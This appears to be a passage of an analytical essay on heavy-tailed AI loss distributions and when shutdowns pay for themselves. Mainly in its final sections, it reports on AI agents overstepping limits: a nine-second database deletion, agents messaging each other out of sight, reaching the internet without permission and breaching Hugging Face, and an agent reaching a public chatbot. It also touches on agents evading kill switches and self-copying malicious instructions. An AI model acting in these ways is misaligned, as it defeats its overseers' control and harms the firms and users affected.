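No real shutdown caps losses perfectly. It could hold every incident to $100 million only if the damage built up gradually, someone or something tracked it, and the stop worked every time. None of these conditions held during the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. Even a small failure rate matters when the tail is heavy. If the shutdown fails in one out of ten large incidents, the average remaining loss in the last row rises from $10.9 million to $30.6 million, and those failures cause most of it. The percentages in the table are the most that a cap at $100 million could remove, and how close real shutdowns come to them depends on the way large AI failures unfold.

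The cap also leaves out what the shutdown saves on smaller incidents. An early shutdown may reduce a $50 million loss to $5 million, and that saving would add to the savings from the cap.

### The effect of the loss ceiling

At an exponent of 0.7 the expected loss is finite only because of the ceiling, so its value depends on where the analyst puts that ceiling. If *b* is the ceiling in millions, and any loss that would have gone beyond it counts as exactly *b*, Philbrick's formula for limited losses gives an average of

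(*b*^(1 − α) − α) / (1 − α)

The expected loss per incident is $103 million with a ceiling of $100 billion and $208 million with a ceiling of $1 trillion. It doubles because the assumed worst case is larger, although the observed incidents are the same. This is the same doubling from band to band, since the higher ceiling adds one more band.

The ceiling matters less at higher exponents. At 1.5, a ceiling of $1 trillion lowers the average by less than a tenth of a percent. At 1.1, it lowers the average from $11.0 million to $8.5 million and the share that the cap removes from 57 to 45 percent. The 57 percent in the table therefore includes a good deal of damage from incidents larger than $1 trillion.

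We can't tell from data where the upper limit on losses lies. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) explain in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* that a distribution with a remote limit looks the same as one without any limit until losses come close to it, and hardly any do. The limit has to come from outside knowledge. Their examples include that a war cannot kill more than the world's population and that a firm cannot lose more than it is worth. The damage an AI system does to everybody has no obvious limit below the size of the economy, and some of that damage may not be economic.

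The way the analyst applies the ceiling also affects the average loss, though less. Philbrick's formula counts any loss above the ceiling as a loss at the ceiling, which gives an average of $208 million. Discarding those losses and spreading their probability over the smaller ones lowers the average to $145 million. Taleb and Cirillo prefer a smooth transformation that compresses the largest losses towards the ceiling, which gives about $186 million in this example. Chen and Wang warn that putting bounds on an infinite-mean model can give varying or even misleading results. Here, though, a tenfold higher ceiling doubles the average under all three methods, and a $100 million cap removes between 92 and 95 percent of it.

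With a working cap, the firm would also have less need to agree on the ceiling for losses. The remaining loss is $10.9 million per incident whether the ceiling is $100 billion or $1 trillion, because no incident gets near either. The ceiling affects only the estimate of what the cap saves, which is $92 million with the lower ceiling and $197 million with the higher one. Both far exceed the cap's $1 million cost. Disagreement about the ceiling would change the decision only if the shutdown cost between $92 million and $197 million.

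### What to expect once an incident has begun to grow

Partway through an incident, damage has already reached $10 million and the agents are still running. The operator wants to know how much more damage to expect.

If a loss has passed *u*, the chance that it also passes some larger size *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α divided by (*m*/*u*)^α, which is (*u*/*x*)^α. This is a Pareto distribution with the same exponent, except that it now starts at *u*. Its mean is *u* × α/(α − 1), and subtracting the *u* that the firm has already lost leaves

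expected further loss = *u* / (α − 1)

At an exponent of 1.5, the expected further loss is twice the damage so far. After losing $10 million, the firm should expect to lose another $20 million, and after $100 million, another $200 million. Philbrick works through the same case with insurance claims, where claims that pass $100,000 exceed it by $200,000 on average. At an exponent of 1.1, the expected further loss is ten times the damage so far.

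With heavy-tailed losses, the more an incident has already cost, the more it can be expected to cost from then on. Taleb says that there is no typical large deviation in this case, because knowing that a loss is large isn't enough to estimate its size. Under the exponential distribution in the first table, the expected further loss is always $2 million, whether the incident has cost $1 million or $100 million so far. Most people's intuition is probably closer to the exponential case, or to the idea that a disaster that has already done so much damage must be nearly over.

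So the case for stopping gets stronger as an incident grows. In the stopping rule, *p* × *s* × *L* > *C*, *L* becomes the loss still to come, and *p* is close to 1 because the visible damage shows that the failure is real. If a stop saves 70 percent of the further loss and the exponent is 1.5, the firm should be willing to pay up to $14 million for it once the damage has reached $10 million, and up to $140 million at $100 million. Under the exponential distribution, the limit would be $1.4 million at every stage. Stopping one group of agents costs only $0.2 million, so it is worthwhile under either distribution. Cutting off every customer might cost $20 million, which would never be worthwhile under the exponential distribution but becomes so at an exponent of 1.5 once the damage passes about $14 million.

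This reasoning uses only the size of the damage so far. An engineer who can see that the fault affects a single customer has better information and should use it. If losses have a ceiling, the expected further loss also can't keep growing forever. With an exponent of 0.7 and a ceiling of $1 trillion, it is about $1 billion after $10 million of damage and about $5 billion after $100 million. It peaks when the damage reaches roughly $300 billion, then shrinks as the damage approaches the ceiling.

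The formula suggests a simple check on past data, which is to plot, for each loss size, the average amount by which larger losses exceed it. If the losses follow a Pareto distribution, the points should lie on a rising straight line. Chen and Wang caution that this check fails when the mean is infinite, because a finite record still gives a finite average, with no true value for it to approach. Klar (2023), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, adds that the plot behaves in a non-standard way even when the mean is finite, if the variance is infinite, as it is with an exponent of 1.5. He proposes a different plot that works for any exponent.

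### Why past averages usually understate the loss

Suppose the firm's losses have an exponent of 1.1, so that the true average is $11 million, and it has recorded 100 incidents. About one incident in 100 causes a loss above $66 million, and these losses account for about two-thirds of the true average. The firm can expect its records to include only one such loss, and there is a 37 percent chance that they include none. In that case, the average of its recorded losses will be around $3.8 million, about a third of the true figure.

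Most firms' loss records would give an average that is too low, though occasionally a record would include a huge loss and give one that is too high. For the distribution behind the "80/20 rule", in which a fifth of the cases account for four-fifths of the total, Taleb puts the share of observations below the true mean at 92 percent. He also writes that an average needs about 100 billion observations from this distribution to gain the stability that 30 observations provide for a bell curve.

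No company will ever have 100 billion AI incidents to average. So if the exponent is near 1, a firm that intends to average its loss data would gain little by waiting for better data before deciding on a shutdown.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) compared the average death toll of recorded wars with the mean implied by a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to those tolls. The distribution allowed for wars larger than any so far, up to a ceiling of the world's population. When they included smaller conflicts as well as large ones, the implied mean was almost three times the recorded average. This result depends on the fitted tail being right, but using the recorded average instead means assuming that no war can be worse than the worst on record.

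Taleb makes the same point about flood defences. An engineer who builds a levee to withstand the highest flood on record treats any higher flood as impossible. But that flood exceeded the previous record, so a levee built to the previous record would have failed.

Real losses from cyber incidents, a neighbouring field, look much like this. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) analyses a commercial database of these incidents. The 668 losses in the information sector had a median of about $38,000 and an average of $12 million. The largest loss, $5 billion, made up 62 percent of the sector's total. Without it, the average would have been $4.6 million.

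### Estimating the exponent, and what errors do

A better method is to estimate the exponent first and calculate the mean from it. The exponent describes how quickly losses thin out with size, and every incident above the minimum carries some information about that, including the moderate ones. The standard estimate is

α ≈ *n* / (sum of ln(loss/*m*))

where *n* is the number of losses and ln is the natural logarithm. Taking logarithms tames the extremes. A $1 billion loss counts a thousand times as much as a $1 million loss in an ordinary average, but its logarithm is only three times that of a $10 million loss.

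Philbrick tested this on 25 artificial losses he generated with a true exponent of 1. The logarithmic method gave 0.955. Choosing the exponent whose theoretical mean matched the sample average gave 1.192. The theoretical mean is infinite when the exponent is 1 or less, but a sample average is always finite, so this second method always gives a value above 1 and overestimates any true exponent of 1 or less. Philbrick also treated the five largest losses as known only to exceed four times the minimum. The logarithmic method, adjusted for this, gave 0.998. A firm can use the same adjustment when its worst incidents are still in court and have no final figure.

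These estimates imply very different savings. For incidents that start at $1 million, with a cap at $100 million and a ceiling of $1 trillion, the cap saves $9.2 million per incident at the true exponent of 1. The logarithmic method's estimate of 0.955 gives a saving of $14.0 million, about 50 percent too high. The other method's estimate of 1.192 gives $1.8 million, about 80 percent too low. Both errors occurred even though the losses came from a perfect Pareto distribution.

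The standard error of the estimated exponent, or the typical size of its error, is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of incidents. With 25 incidents and an estimate of 1.3, the standard error is 0.26, so the true exponent could easily lie between 1.04 and 1.56. With the same cap, ceiling and cost of $1 million per incident, the shutdown breaks even at an exponent of 1.27. Because that is within the range, 25 incidents are too few to tell whether the shutdown pays for itself.

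| True exponent | Saving per incident | Does the shutdown pay at $1 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | $0.13 million | No |
| 1.30 | $0.78 million | No |
| 1.04 | $6.4 million | Yes |

Based on the best single estimate of the exponent, the firm should not install the shutdown. But if it considers the three exponents equally likely, the average saving is $2.4 million per incident, and it should install the shutdown. An exponent lower than expected increases the saving much more than a higher one reduces it, so ignoring the uncertainty undervalues the shutdown. The firm would need about 1,900 incidents to distinguish 1.30 from 1.27 by even one standard error.

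Some infrastructure operators do have that much data. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages in large events*, analysed 558 large events in six years of records from an American electricity distributor. Measuring an index of event size and frequency to within 10 percent takes 199 large events (about two years of data) if the index uses logarithms, and 1,090 (nearly 12 years) if it doesn't. They note that when the exponent is between 1 and 1.5, the mean exists but is hard to calculate from limited data.

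Their data also show that a single exponent can hide differences between causes. The estimated exponent was 1.3 for all events together, but 0.5 for those due mainly to weather and 2.5 for those with miscellaneous causes. The weather estimate is rough because it is based on only 29 events. An AI operator may have the same problem if most of its incidents are wrong refunds, which stay small, and a few are corrupted backups, which can cause much larger losses. A combined estimate would mostly reflect the refunds, even though the backups would account for most of the largest losses. The firm would do better to estimate the two separately, although it would then have even fewer incidents to use in the estimate for backups.

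The analyst also has to choose where the tail begins. Chen and Wang report that people often use only the largest 1 to 5 percent of losses, and look for a range of cut-offs over which the estimate stays stable. Sometimes no such range exists. With 1,000 incidents, using the largest 1 to 5 percent leaves 10 to 50 data points and a standard error of 14 to 32 percent of the exponent. They also note that the estimate is sensitive to dependence between successive losses, which is a concern when many incidents come from the same model.

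Losses may not follow a Pareto distribution. Pareto losses form a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, so analysts have often just drawn the best-fitting line through such a chart. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), a study of large cyber incidents, explains why this misleads. The few largest losses vary widely by chance, the line often includes small losses that don't follow the pattern, and another distribution may fit just as well or better. The paper's test fits a Pareto distribution, measures the largest gap between it and the data, and then generates many artificial data sets from the fitted distribution. If more than a tenth of the artificial sets show a larger gap than the real one, the Pareto distribution remains plausible. The paper also compares it with rival distributions. Passing the test doesn't prove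 that the pattern continues beyond the largest loss on record, and most of the shutdown's value may come from guarding against losses larger than that.

An exponent taken from the literature needs checking, because it may be either the tail exponent or the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher. Henderson and colleagues quote the density exponent. Mistaking a density exponent of 1.7 for a tail exponent would change the calculated saving per incident from $197 million to $57,000.

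How analysts treat suspicious data can matter as much as the formula they use. Peters and colleagues point out that some of the huge cyber losses in their database may never have become real costs, which is a reason to trim them before estimating the exponent. Taleb objects to removing outliers unless they are errors, because doing so distorts the expected loss. Peters and colleagues tried several estimators with different amounts of trimming and got widely varying exponents. Depending on which exponent they used to calculate insurance premiums, the same risk ranged from affordable to uninsurable.

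## How heavy is the tail of AI losses likely to be?

A shutdown that caps losses at $100 million could save the firm $10,000 or $197 million per incident, depending on the tail exponent. Nobody appears to have estimated that exponent for AI losses, because the data don't exist. According to *Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026), a post from the consultancy Oxford Economics, there is no consistent way to track what AI incidents cost. Listed companies have to discuss AI risks in their public filings, but their generic language reveals little about how often incidents happen or how bad they are. Oxford Economics has drafted a scheme for recording the costs in American financial firms, but has not yet tested it with people who work there.

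### What the incident databases contain

The public databases are essentially collections of news stories. The three that *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) draws on (the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository) all rely on public reports, so a loss that a company settles quietly may never appear. Trout and colleagues write that agents often fail silently and keep producing plausible but wrong results, so even the operator may not know about a loss. Developers have detailed logs of their own failures but keep them private.

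Unlike most incident trackers, the MIT AI Incident Tracker rates severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses its 1,498 incidents as of June 2026. Only 314 of them fall under system safety, failures and limitations, the category closest to what the firm wants to stop, while 567 involve malicious actors. Each incident is rated for ten kinds of harm, but the ratings are ranks. They show that one harm is worse than another but not how many times worse, so they can't be used to estimate a tail exponent.

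In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, the amount of coverage per incident is heavy-tailed. The average incident has 4.87 news reports, a few have far more, and the fitted exponent is about 2.53. This exponent describes coverage, not losses, and nobody knows how the two are related. If losses grew with the square of coverage, for example, an incident with ten times the coverage would cause a hundred times the losses, and the exponent for losses would be half the exponent for coverage.

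Analysts therefore borrow data from other fields. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for pricing insurance on AI agents, checks its categories of loss against 10,037 public cyber incidents, and all but one fit. The paper states that this does not show how often agents will cause such losses.

### Exponents from neighbouring fields

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 data breaches, mostly in the United States, and measured each by the number of personal identities lost. Above about 70,000 identities, the sizes follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1, over more than three orders of magnitude. A more flexible curve that can bend downwards fit the data better below 70,000 identities, but no better above that size.

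The distribution stayed the same while the number of breaches per year rose sharply, and it looked the same for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. That stability makes the exponent more appealing as an estimate for AI losses, but it was measured in identities rather than dollars. Henderson and colleagues cite research in which the loss per record falls as breaches get larger. If ten times as many records cost only five times as much, an exponent of 0.7 for records becomes 1.0 for money.

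Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, measured losses in dollars for 99 events at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009. Each event killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. The exponent was again 0.7, give or take 0.1. They compared these losses with the industry's own forecasts, which engineers make by mapping out chains of component failures and human errors and combining their probabilities. The forecast frequency of accidents above $1 billion was about a hundred times too low.

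After Chernobyl in 1986, the number of events fell from 3.6 a year to slightly more than 2, but the proportion of large losses to small ones did not detectably change. Reactors already have automatic shutdown, so the exponent of 0.7 largely describes losses that occurred despite it. Sornette and colleagues warn that the database they used, which another researcher compiled partly from newspapers, is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

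The most recent estimate comes from Henderson and colleagues, who used a language model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They found more than 150 events that hit at least two organisations, including four catastrophes such as the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update disabled computers at many companies at once. The tail exponent for the number of victims is 0.74. They summarise their results by saying that an event ten times larger is five to seven times rarer, which corresponds to exponents between 0.70 and 0.85.

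| Losses | Unit | Events | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data breaches (Maillart and Sornette) | Identities | 956, fitted above 70,000 identities | 0.7 |
| Nuclear accidents (Sornette and colleagues) | Dollars | 99 | 0.7 |
| Cyber events with several victims (Henderson and colleagues) | Victims | More than 150 | 0.74 |
| Power failures at one distributor (Ahmad and Dobson) | Outages per event | 558 | 1.3 |

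Henderson and colleagues also estimate how often a cyber event could cost $100 billion or more. They value the largest event in their data at $2 billion and expect a $200 billion event once every 206 years on average. They think the insurance industry could bear such a loss, since two natural disasters in the last 20 years cost more than $200 billion each.

That figure is less reliable than it looks. It is the average waiting time across 10,000 refits to resampled data, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Refits in which such an event almost never happens pull the average up. Their data imply an event as large as the largest recent one about every four years. Scaling that rate with the exponent of 0.74 gives a $200 billion event about every 130 years and a $100 billion event about every 75.

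The starting value of $2 billion matters even more. It rests on an estimate of $1.7 billion for the CrowdStrike outage, whereas Trout and colleagues put the American losses alone at tens of billions. If the largest recent event cost $20 billion, a $200 billion event would be only ten times larger, and Henderson and colleagues calculate a waiting time of 28 years for an event that much larger. So experts disagree by a factor of ten or more about the cost of one of the best-known computer failures in history, and AI incidents are much less well documented.

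### How an accident grows a heavy tail

Sornette and colleagues offer a simple model of why such losses might be heavy-tailed. An accident begins with some small damage. With probability β it breaks through to the next level, where it does Λ times as much damage as at the level before, and it continues until it fails to break through. The result depends on Λ:

- If Λ is below 1, each level adds less than the last, and the total can't exceed a fixed limit.
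- If Λ is exactly 1, the losses follow an exponential distribution, so very large ones are practically impossible.
- If Λ is above 1, the losses have a Pareto tail.

In the last case, each further level multiplies the damage by Λ and the probability by β. The exponent therefore has to satisfy Λ^(−α) = β, which gives

α = ln(1/β) / ln Λ

Suppose a failure at the firm has a one in two chance of spreading from each system to the next, and the damage triples each time it spreads. The tail exponent is then ln 2 / ln 3, or 0.63. If monitoring and shutdown cut the chance of spreading to one in four, the exponent rises to 1.26. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and a ceiling of $1 trillion, the average loss falls from about $440 million to $4.7 million. Halving the chance of spreading at every step removes about 99 percent of the expected loss because the effect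 compounds. A cap would limit only the largest losses and leave the exponent unchanged.

The same compounding makes the exponent very hard to predict. When Sornette and colleagues fitted the model to the nuclear forecasts, they got a β of about 0.90 and a Λ of about 1.05, which imply an exponent of 2.2. The actual losses gave 0.95 and 1.10, which imply an exponent of 0.54, somewhat below their direct estimate of 0.7. An error of about 5 percent in each input is enough to make a risk appear to have a stable average when its average is infinite unless losses have a ceiling. Nobody can estimate the chance that a failure will spread between AI agents to within 5 percent, so the model explains how a heavy tail could arise but can't be used to predict how heavy it will be.

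### Why AI losses might have the same shape

AI systems share suppliers to an unusual degree. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide about 80 percent of the models that businesses use, and three provide roughly 60 percent of the cloud computing. A flaw in one supplier's product can reach every application built on it. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o more flattering, then withdrew it a week later because the model was reinforcing some users' delusions. A security flaw in Salesforce's agent product affected all agents built with it.

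Maillart and Sornette show how differences in the size of organisations can produce an exponent near 0.7. Organisations ten times as large are about ten times as rare, so the exponent for size is 1. The size of the worst breaches grows with the number of employees to the power of 1.3. If a breach can expose most of what an organisation holds, the exponent for breaches is 1/1.3, or 0.77. They infer that once intruders are inside, stealing many identities is hardly more difficult than stealing a few.

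Similarly, an agent with broad permissions can delete all customers' records about as easily as one customer's. But with only three main model providers, the tail for AI may not be smooth. Most incidents could stay small while a rare one hits a large share of the market, and an exponent fitted to the small incidents would not reflect that risk.

Failures could also spread from agent to agent. Researchers have shown that malicious instructions can copy themselves between agents and that agents can reinforce each other's mistakes. Trout and colleagues knew of no such failure that had persisted or caused a catastrophic loss, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer had coordinated through their improvised message board.

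Some factors also limit this spread. Most application developers keep a backup model from another provider, and frequent updates give a hidden flaw less time to do damage. People also react to protect themselves, as when companies still unaffected by the NotPetya cyberattack switched off their computers to avoid infection. Henderson and colleagues think such reactions may make their own forecast too pessimistic. In the accident model, these reactions lower β as an accident grows, which thins the far end of the tail.

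Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, see signs that the tail is getting heavier. In 2022, a typical case was an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google over false AI-generated claims, which it said had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Lawsuits over deaths have followed.

However, the largest recorded loss grows with the number of incidents, even if the exponent never changes. Their index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Quadrupling the number of incidents multiplies the typical largest loss by about 2.5 if the exponent is 1.5, and by about seven if it is 0.7. The increase from a refund to a loss of tens of millions is much larger, but a handful of prominent cases can't establish a trend in the exponent.

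### How the borrowed exponents could mislead

Selective reporting can make a tail look heavier than it is if larger losses within the tail are more likely to be reported. Missing smaller incidents doesn't bias the estimate if the fit starts above them, as it does for the data breaches. Suppose the chance that a loss reaches the database doubles with each tenfold increase in size, from one in eight at $1 million to certainty at $1 billion. A true exponent of 1.0 would then be estimated as 0.7. This is a mild bias for a database that depends on newspapers. If companies settle their largest claims in secret, the tail could instead look lighter than it is.

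The Pareto distribution may also be the wrong curve. Two alternatives fitted the cyber data slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both have tails that eventually fall faster than the Pareto's. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure Pareto distribution because they wanted a worst case.

Every organisation has a limit on what it can lose. Maillart and Sornette found that the tail ends at a higher point for larger organisations. A tail exponent for a whole industry therefore doesn't describe one small firm, whose losses would stop well short of the industry's largest unless its agents can damage other people's systems.

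Finally, using one exponent for all AI harm could hide differences between kinds of harm, just as the single figure for power failures hid differences between causes. Giudici and colleagues found that environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms were the most concentrated of the ten kinds. Suppose 95 percent of incidents are of a kind with an exponent of 2 and 5 percent are of a kind with an exponent of 0.7, with losses for both starting at $1 million. Each kind would then make up about half of the incidents above $10 million, but the rarer kind would make up more than 99 percent of those above $1 billion.

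### Estimating losses that have never occurred

With so little data, one could ask experts to estimate the losses. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining scenario writing with the work of underwriters, the people at insurance companies who assess and price risks. The proposal is modelled on a US terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. In one of the programme's scenarios, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The programme tells insurers the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and asks them to estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' medical costs.

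For AI, the procedure would go as follows:

1. One team writes a detailed scenario, such as a terrorist using an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreading it in New York subway cars.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates its probability over a given period and the loss if it happens.
3. Analysts multiply the two and add the result to the expected loss from the kinds of incident that have already occurred.
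4. They publish the scenario and the new total, and the process starts again with another scenario.

Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is meant to stop a vivid story from inflating its own probability.

Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who ignores imagined events will underestimate the expected loss. But the proof measures the shortfall against the speculators' estimate, so it assumes this estimate is sound. They concede that estimates of events that haven't happened can't be checked against reality. They treat the underwriters' errors as random and averaging zero, so the errors widen the uncertainty without shifting the expected loss. If all the underwriters share a mistaken belief about what AI can do, adding scenarios won't correct it.

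The mathematics also requires a finite average loss and a moment-generating function, which is a formula that gives the mean, the variance and the higher moments. Pareto losses meet both conditions only if they are capped, and the answer then again depends heavily on the cap the analyst chooses.

Underwriters probably cannot estimate the exponent reliably. Suppose they put the yearly chance of an AI loss above $1 billion at 1 in 100, and of one above $10 billion at 1 in 500. The larger loss is five times rarer, which means an exponent of 0.7. If they had said 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 500, the exponent would be 1.0, and it is doubtful that anyone can tell those two probabilities apart by judgement.

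Experts have a mixed record of estimating the risk of nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues write that by the 1970s insurers were rating nuclear incidents remarkably accurately despite having little data, helped by their own engineers and inspections. But the engineering forecasts were wrong by a factor of a hundred for the largest losses, where experts had the fewest past cases to learn from. Forecasting AI catastrophes is closer to forecasting those largest losses.

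*Dark Speculation* contains no loss figure for AI, and any figure the procedure produced would deserve little confidence. The scenarios may be more useful than the numbers, because a good scenario identifies a step where somebody could have intervened. A firm needs to know this to decide where a stop should act.

### A defensible range

For AI failures that can spread between systems or customers, a tail exponent between about 0.7 and 1.4 is defensible. The lower end comes directly from the breaches, the nuclear accidents and the cyber events. The upper end comes from applying the two corrections above to the breaches. Correcting for reporting bias would raise their exponent from 0.7 to 1.0, and converting records into money would raise it to about 1.4. The power failures, at 1.3, also fall within the range. Failures that can't spread, such as individual wrong refunds, probably have a higher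 exponent, perhaps above 2.

With a ceiling of $1 trillion, the firm's $100 million cap saves $197 million per incident at the lower end of this range and about $0.4 million at the upper end. A shutdown that costs $1 million per incident breaks even at 1.27, so it pays for itself over most of the range if it works as well as assumed.

This range rests entirely on analogy and uses no data on AI losses. Even a small amount of direct evidence would improve it. If the exponent is near 1, a public record of 100 AI losses in dollars, complete above some common threshold, would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.1.

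## Which large losses can a shutdown prevent?

At an exponent of 0.7, a shutdown that limits the loss from every incident to $100 million saves $197 million per incident. It can save that much only if it can act on any large failure before the damage passes $100 million. Some failures do all their damage before anything can stop them, and others continue to cause harm after the AI system has stopped.

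### Four kinds of large loss

Shutdown most easily limits damage that builds up while the system runs. Suppose the firm's agents issue wrong refunds worth $50,000 an hour. The firm loses $50,000 if it stops them after one hour and $400,000 if it stops them after eight.

Damage can also spread to other systems. If an agent corrupts a shared file, for example, other agents that rely on it pass the error on. The failure grows faster as it reaches more systems, so stopping it early prevents more loss than in the refund example. But the shutdown has to reach every affected system, and halting only the original agent may change little. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account, and blocks the credentials an agent needs. Salesforce claims this works even on an agent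 that tries to evade it.

A single act, such as the deletion at PocketOS, does all its harm at once, so shutting the system down afterward can only prevent a second act. A backup that the agent had no permission to delete could have saved the data.

Some harm continues where the operator can't stop it, for instance after customer records have leaked or somebody has copied a dangerous model. Stopping the agent then prevents further leaks but doesn't recover what has already leaked. The data breaches used to estimate one of the 0.7 exponents are mostly of this kind. Some of the best evidence that AI losses could be heavy-tailed therefore comes from losses that a late shutdown can't reduce.

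| Kind of loss | Example | Damage if the stop comes after one hour instead of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Builds up at a steady rate | Wrong refunds | One eighth |
| Spreads, doubling every hour | Errors that agents pass on to each other | 1/128 |
| Single act | Deleted database | The same |
| Continues outside the operator's reach | Leaked customer records | The same, unless the leak happens between the two times |

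Suppose that a quarter of the expected loss above $100 million comes from single acts and leaks that no shutdown can prevent. At an exponent of 0.7, the cap then saves $148 million per incident instead of $197 million, and the average remaining loss rises from $10.9 million to about $60 million. A shutdown that costs $1 million per incident still pays for itself many times over, and would break even if it prevented 0.5 percent of the expected loss above the cap. That break-even share rises as the tail gets lighter, to 11 percent at an exponent of 1.0 and 100 percent at 1.27.

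This calculation doesn't hold if different kinds of loss have different exponents. If the heavy tail comes entirely from leaks, and the failures that a shutdown can stop have an exponent of 1.5, the cap saves only about $0.2 million per stoppable incident and doesn't pay for itself.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, similarly place 12 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system on two axes, severity and persistence (how difficult the harm is to interrupt). Their chart can't show whether the most severe losses are also the hardest to interrupt, because they used economic impact as a stand-in for both.

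### The value of speed

Suppose a failure causes $10,000 of damage at first, and the damage doubles every hour. It reaches $20,000 after one hour and $2.56 million after eight, so stopping the failure after one hour instead of eight prevents more than 99% of the damage. The slowest operators gain the most from responding an hour sooner. Stopping after seven hours instead of eight saves $1.28 million, compared with $20,000 for stopping after one hour instead of two.

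Whether the firm can afford to wait for a person depends on how much the damage grows in the meantime. Let *D* be the damage so far, *p* the probability that the failure is real, and *C* the cost of a false stop. If the failure is real, waiting for one doubling time adds another *D*, and waiting for two adds 3*D*. If it isn't real, waiting for a correct judgement saves *C*. The two balance when

longest acceptable wait = doubling time × log₂(1 + (1 − *p*)*C* / (*pD*))

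At the firm, one alarm in three is right and a stop costs $0.2 million, which gives these limits:

| Damage so far | Longest wait if damage doubles every hour | If it doubles every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 4.4 hours | 44 minutes |
| $1 million | 29 minutes | 5 minutes |
| $100 million | 21 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

An engineer who reliably answers within an hour is fast enough if the damage doubles hourly and the monitor catches the failure early. An automatic stop is worth its extra false stops when damage doubles within minutes, or when a failure may have grown large before the alarm. The engineer seldom knows *D* or the doubling time when the alarm arrives. A firm that can't tell how far a failure has gone should plan for the lower rows.

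The firm could also give the engineer a deadline and stop the agents automatically if the engineer misses it. OpenAI has moved towards this since the Hugging Face breach. According to its technical report on the incident, it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after worrying activity surfaces, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Over that hour, damage that doubles every ten minutes would grow 64-fold, compared with twofold if it doubles hourly.

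The average response time is a poor guide to the average damage when damage grows this way. Suppose the engineer responds in one hour on nine nights out of ten and in eight hours on the tenth. The average delay is 1.7 hours, and a delay of that length would cause about $32,000 in damage. But the average damage is $274,000, more than eight times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the slow night.

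Slow responses can even create a heavy tail by themselves. Suppose that damage doubles at a steady pace, and that however long a failure has already run, somebody is equally likely to stop it in the next minute. The final losses then follow a Pareto distribution with the exponent

α = 1.44 × doubling time / average response delay

If damage doubles every hour, an average delay of two hours before shutdown gives a tail exponent of 0.72, and an average delay of one hour gives 1.44. These are close to the ends of the 0.7 to 1.4 range for AI failures that can spread. If losses start at $1 million and are capped at $1 trillion, cutting the average delay from two hours to one reduces the average loss from about $166 million to $3.3 million. An automatic stop at a fixed time would reduce it further, because whenever the stop worked, damage could not grow past that point.

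These figures exaggerate the effect for most failures, because growth slows as a failure runs out of systems to affect. If damage kept doubling, the failure that began with $10,000 would reach $168 billion after a day, far more than a software firm's customers could lose.

A faster shutdown reduces the probability of a leak rather than the size of the loss. If a failing agent has a 5 percent chance each hour of leaking records, the chance of a leak is 5 percent if the firm stops it after one hour and 34 percent if the firm stops it after eight. If a leak would cost $500 million, the seven extra hours add about $143 million to the expected loss. Yet about two times in three, nothing leaks even after eight hours, so the firm may conclude that its slow response was good enough.

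### How quickly people noticed and stopped the failures of 2026

The table gives the timing of four incidents, including the PocketOS deletion and the OpenAI training run in which staff took more than two hours to act on an alarm.

| Incident | Began | Noticed | Stopped | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 24 April | After the deletion | Over within nine seconds | Outage of 30 hours |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | Nobody stopped it at the time | Access to non-public files |
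| Hugging Face | 8 July; breach from 11 July | OpenAI's alert on 19 July | From 20 July | Stolen credentials and private code |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | After about 15 minutes | After about two and a half hours | Agent reached a public chatbot |

The Hugging Face breach had the longest run-up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first relevant event to 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service. In late May, more than six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a later alarm didn't know how significant the messages were. On-call staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June.

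On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the internal service. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, which also deleted the agents' messages, and resumed its evaluations on 7 July. The interruption stopped the visible problem for three days but did not remove its cause, and by 8 July agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best available record of how fast such a failure spreads. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked on OpenAI's premises for six days on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. More than 50 agents had joined in within a few hours of the first message on the evening of 8 July. Roughly 700 were attacking Hugging Face by the afternoon of 11 July, and about 1,200 had taken part in the exchange of messages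 by the end of 13 July.

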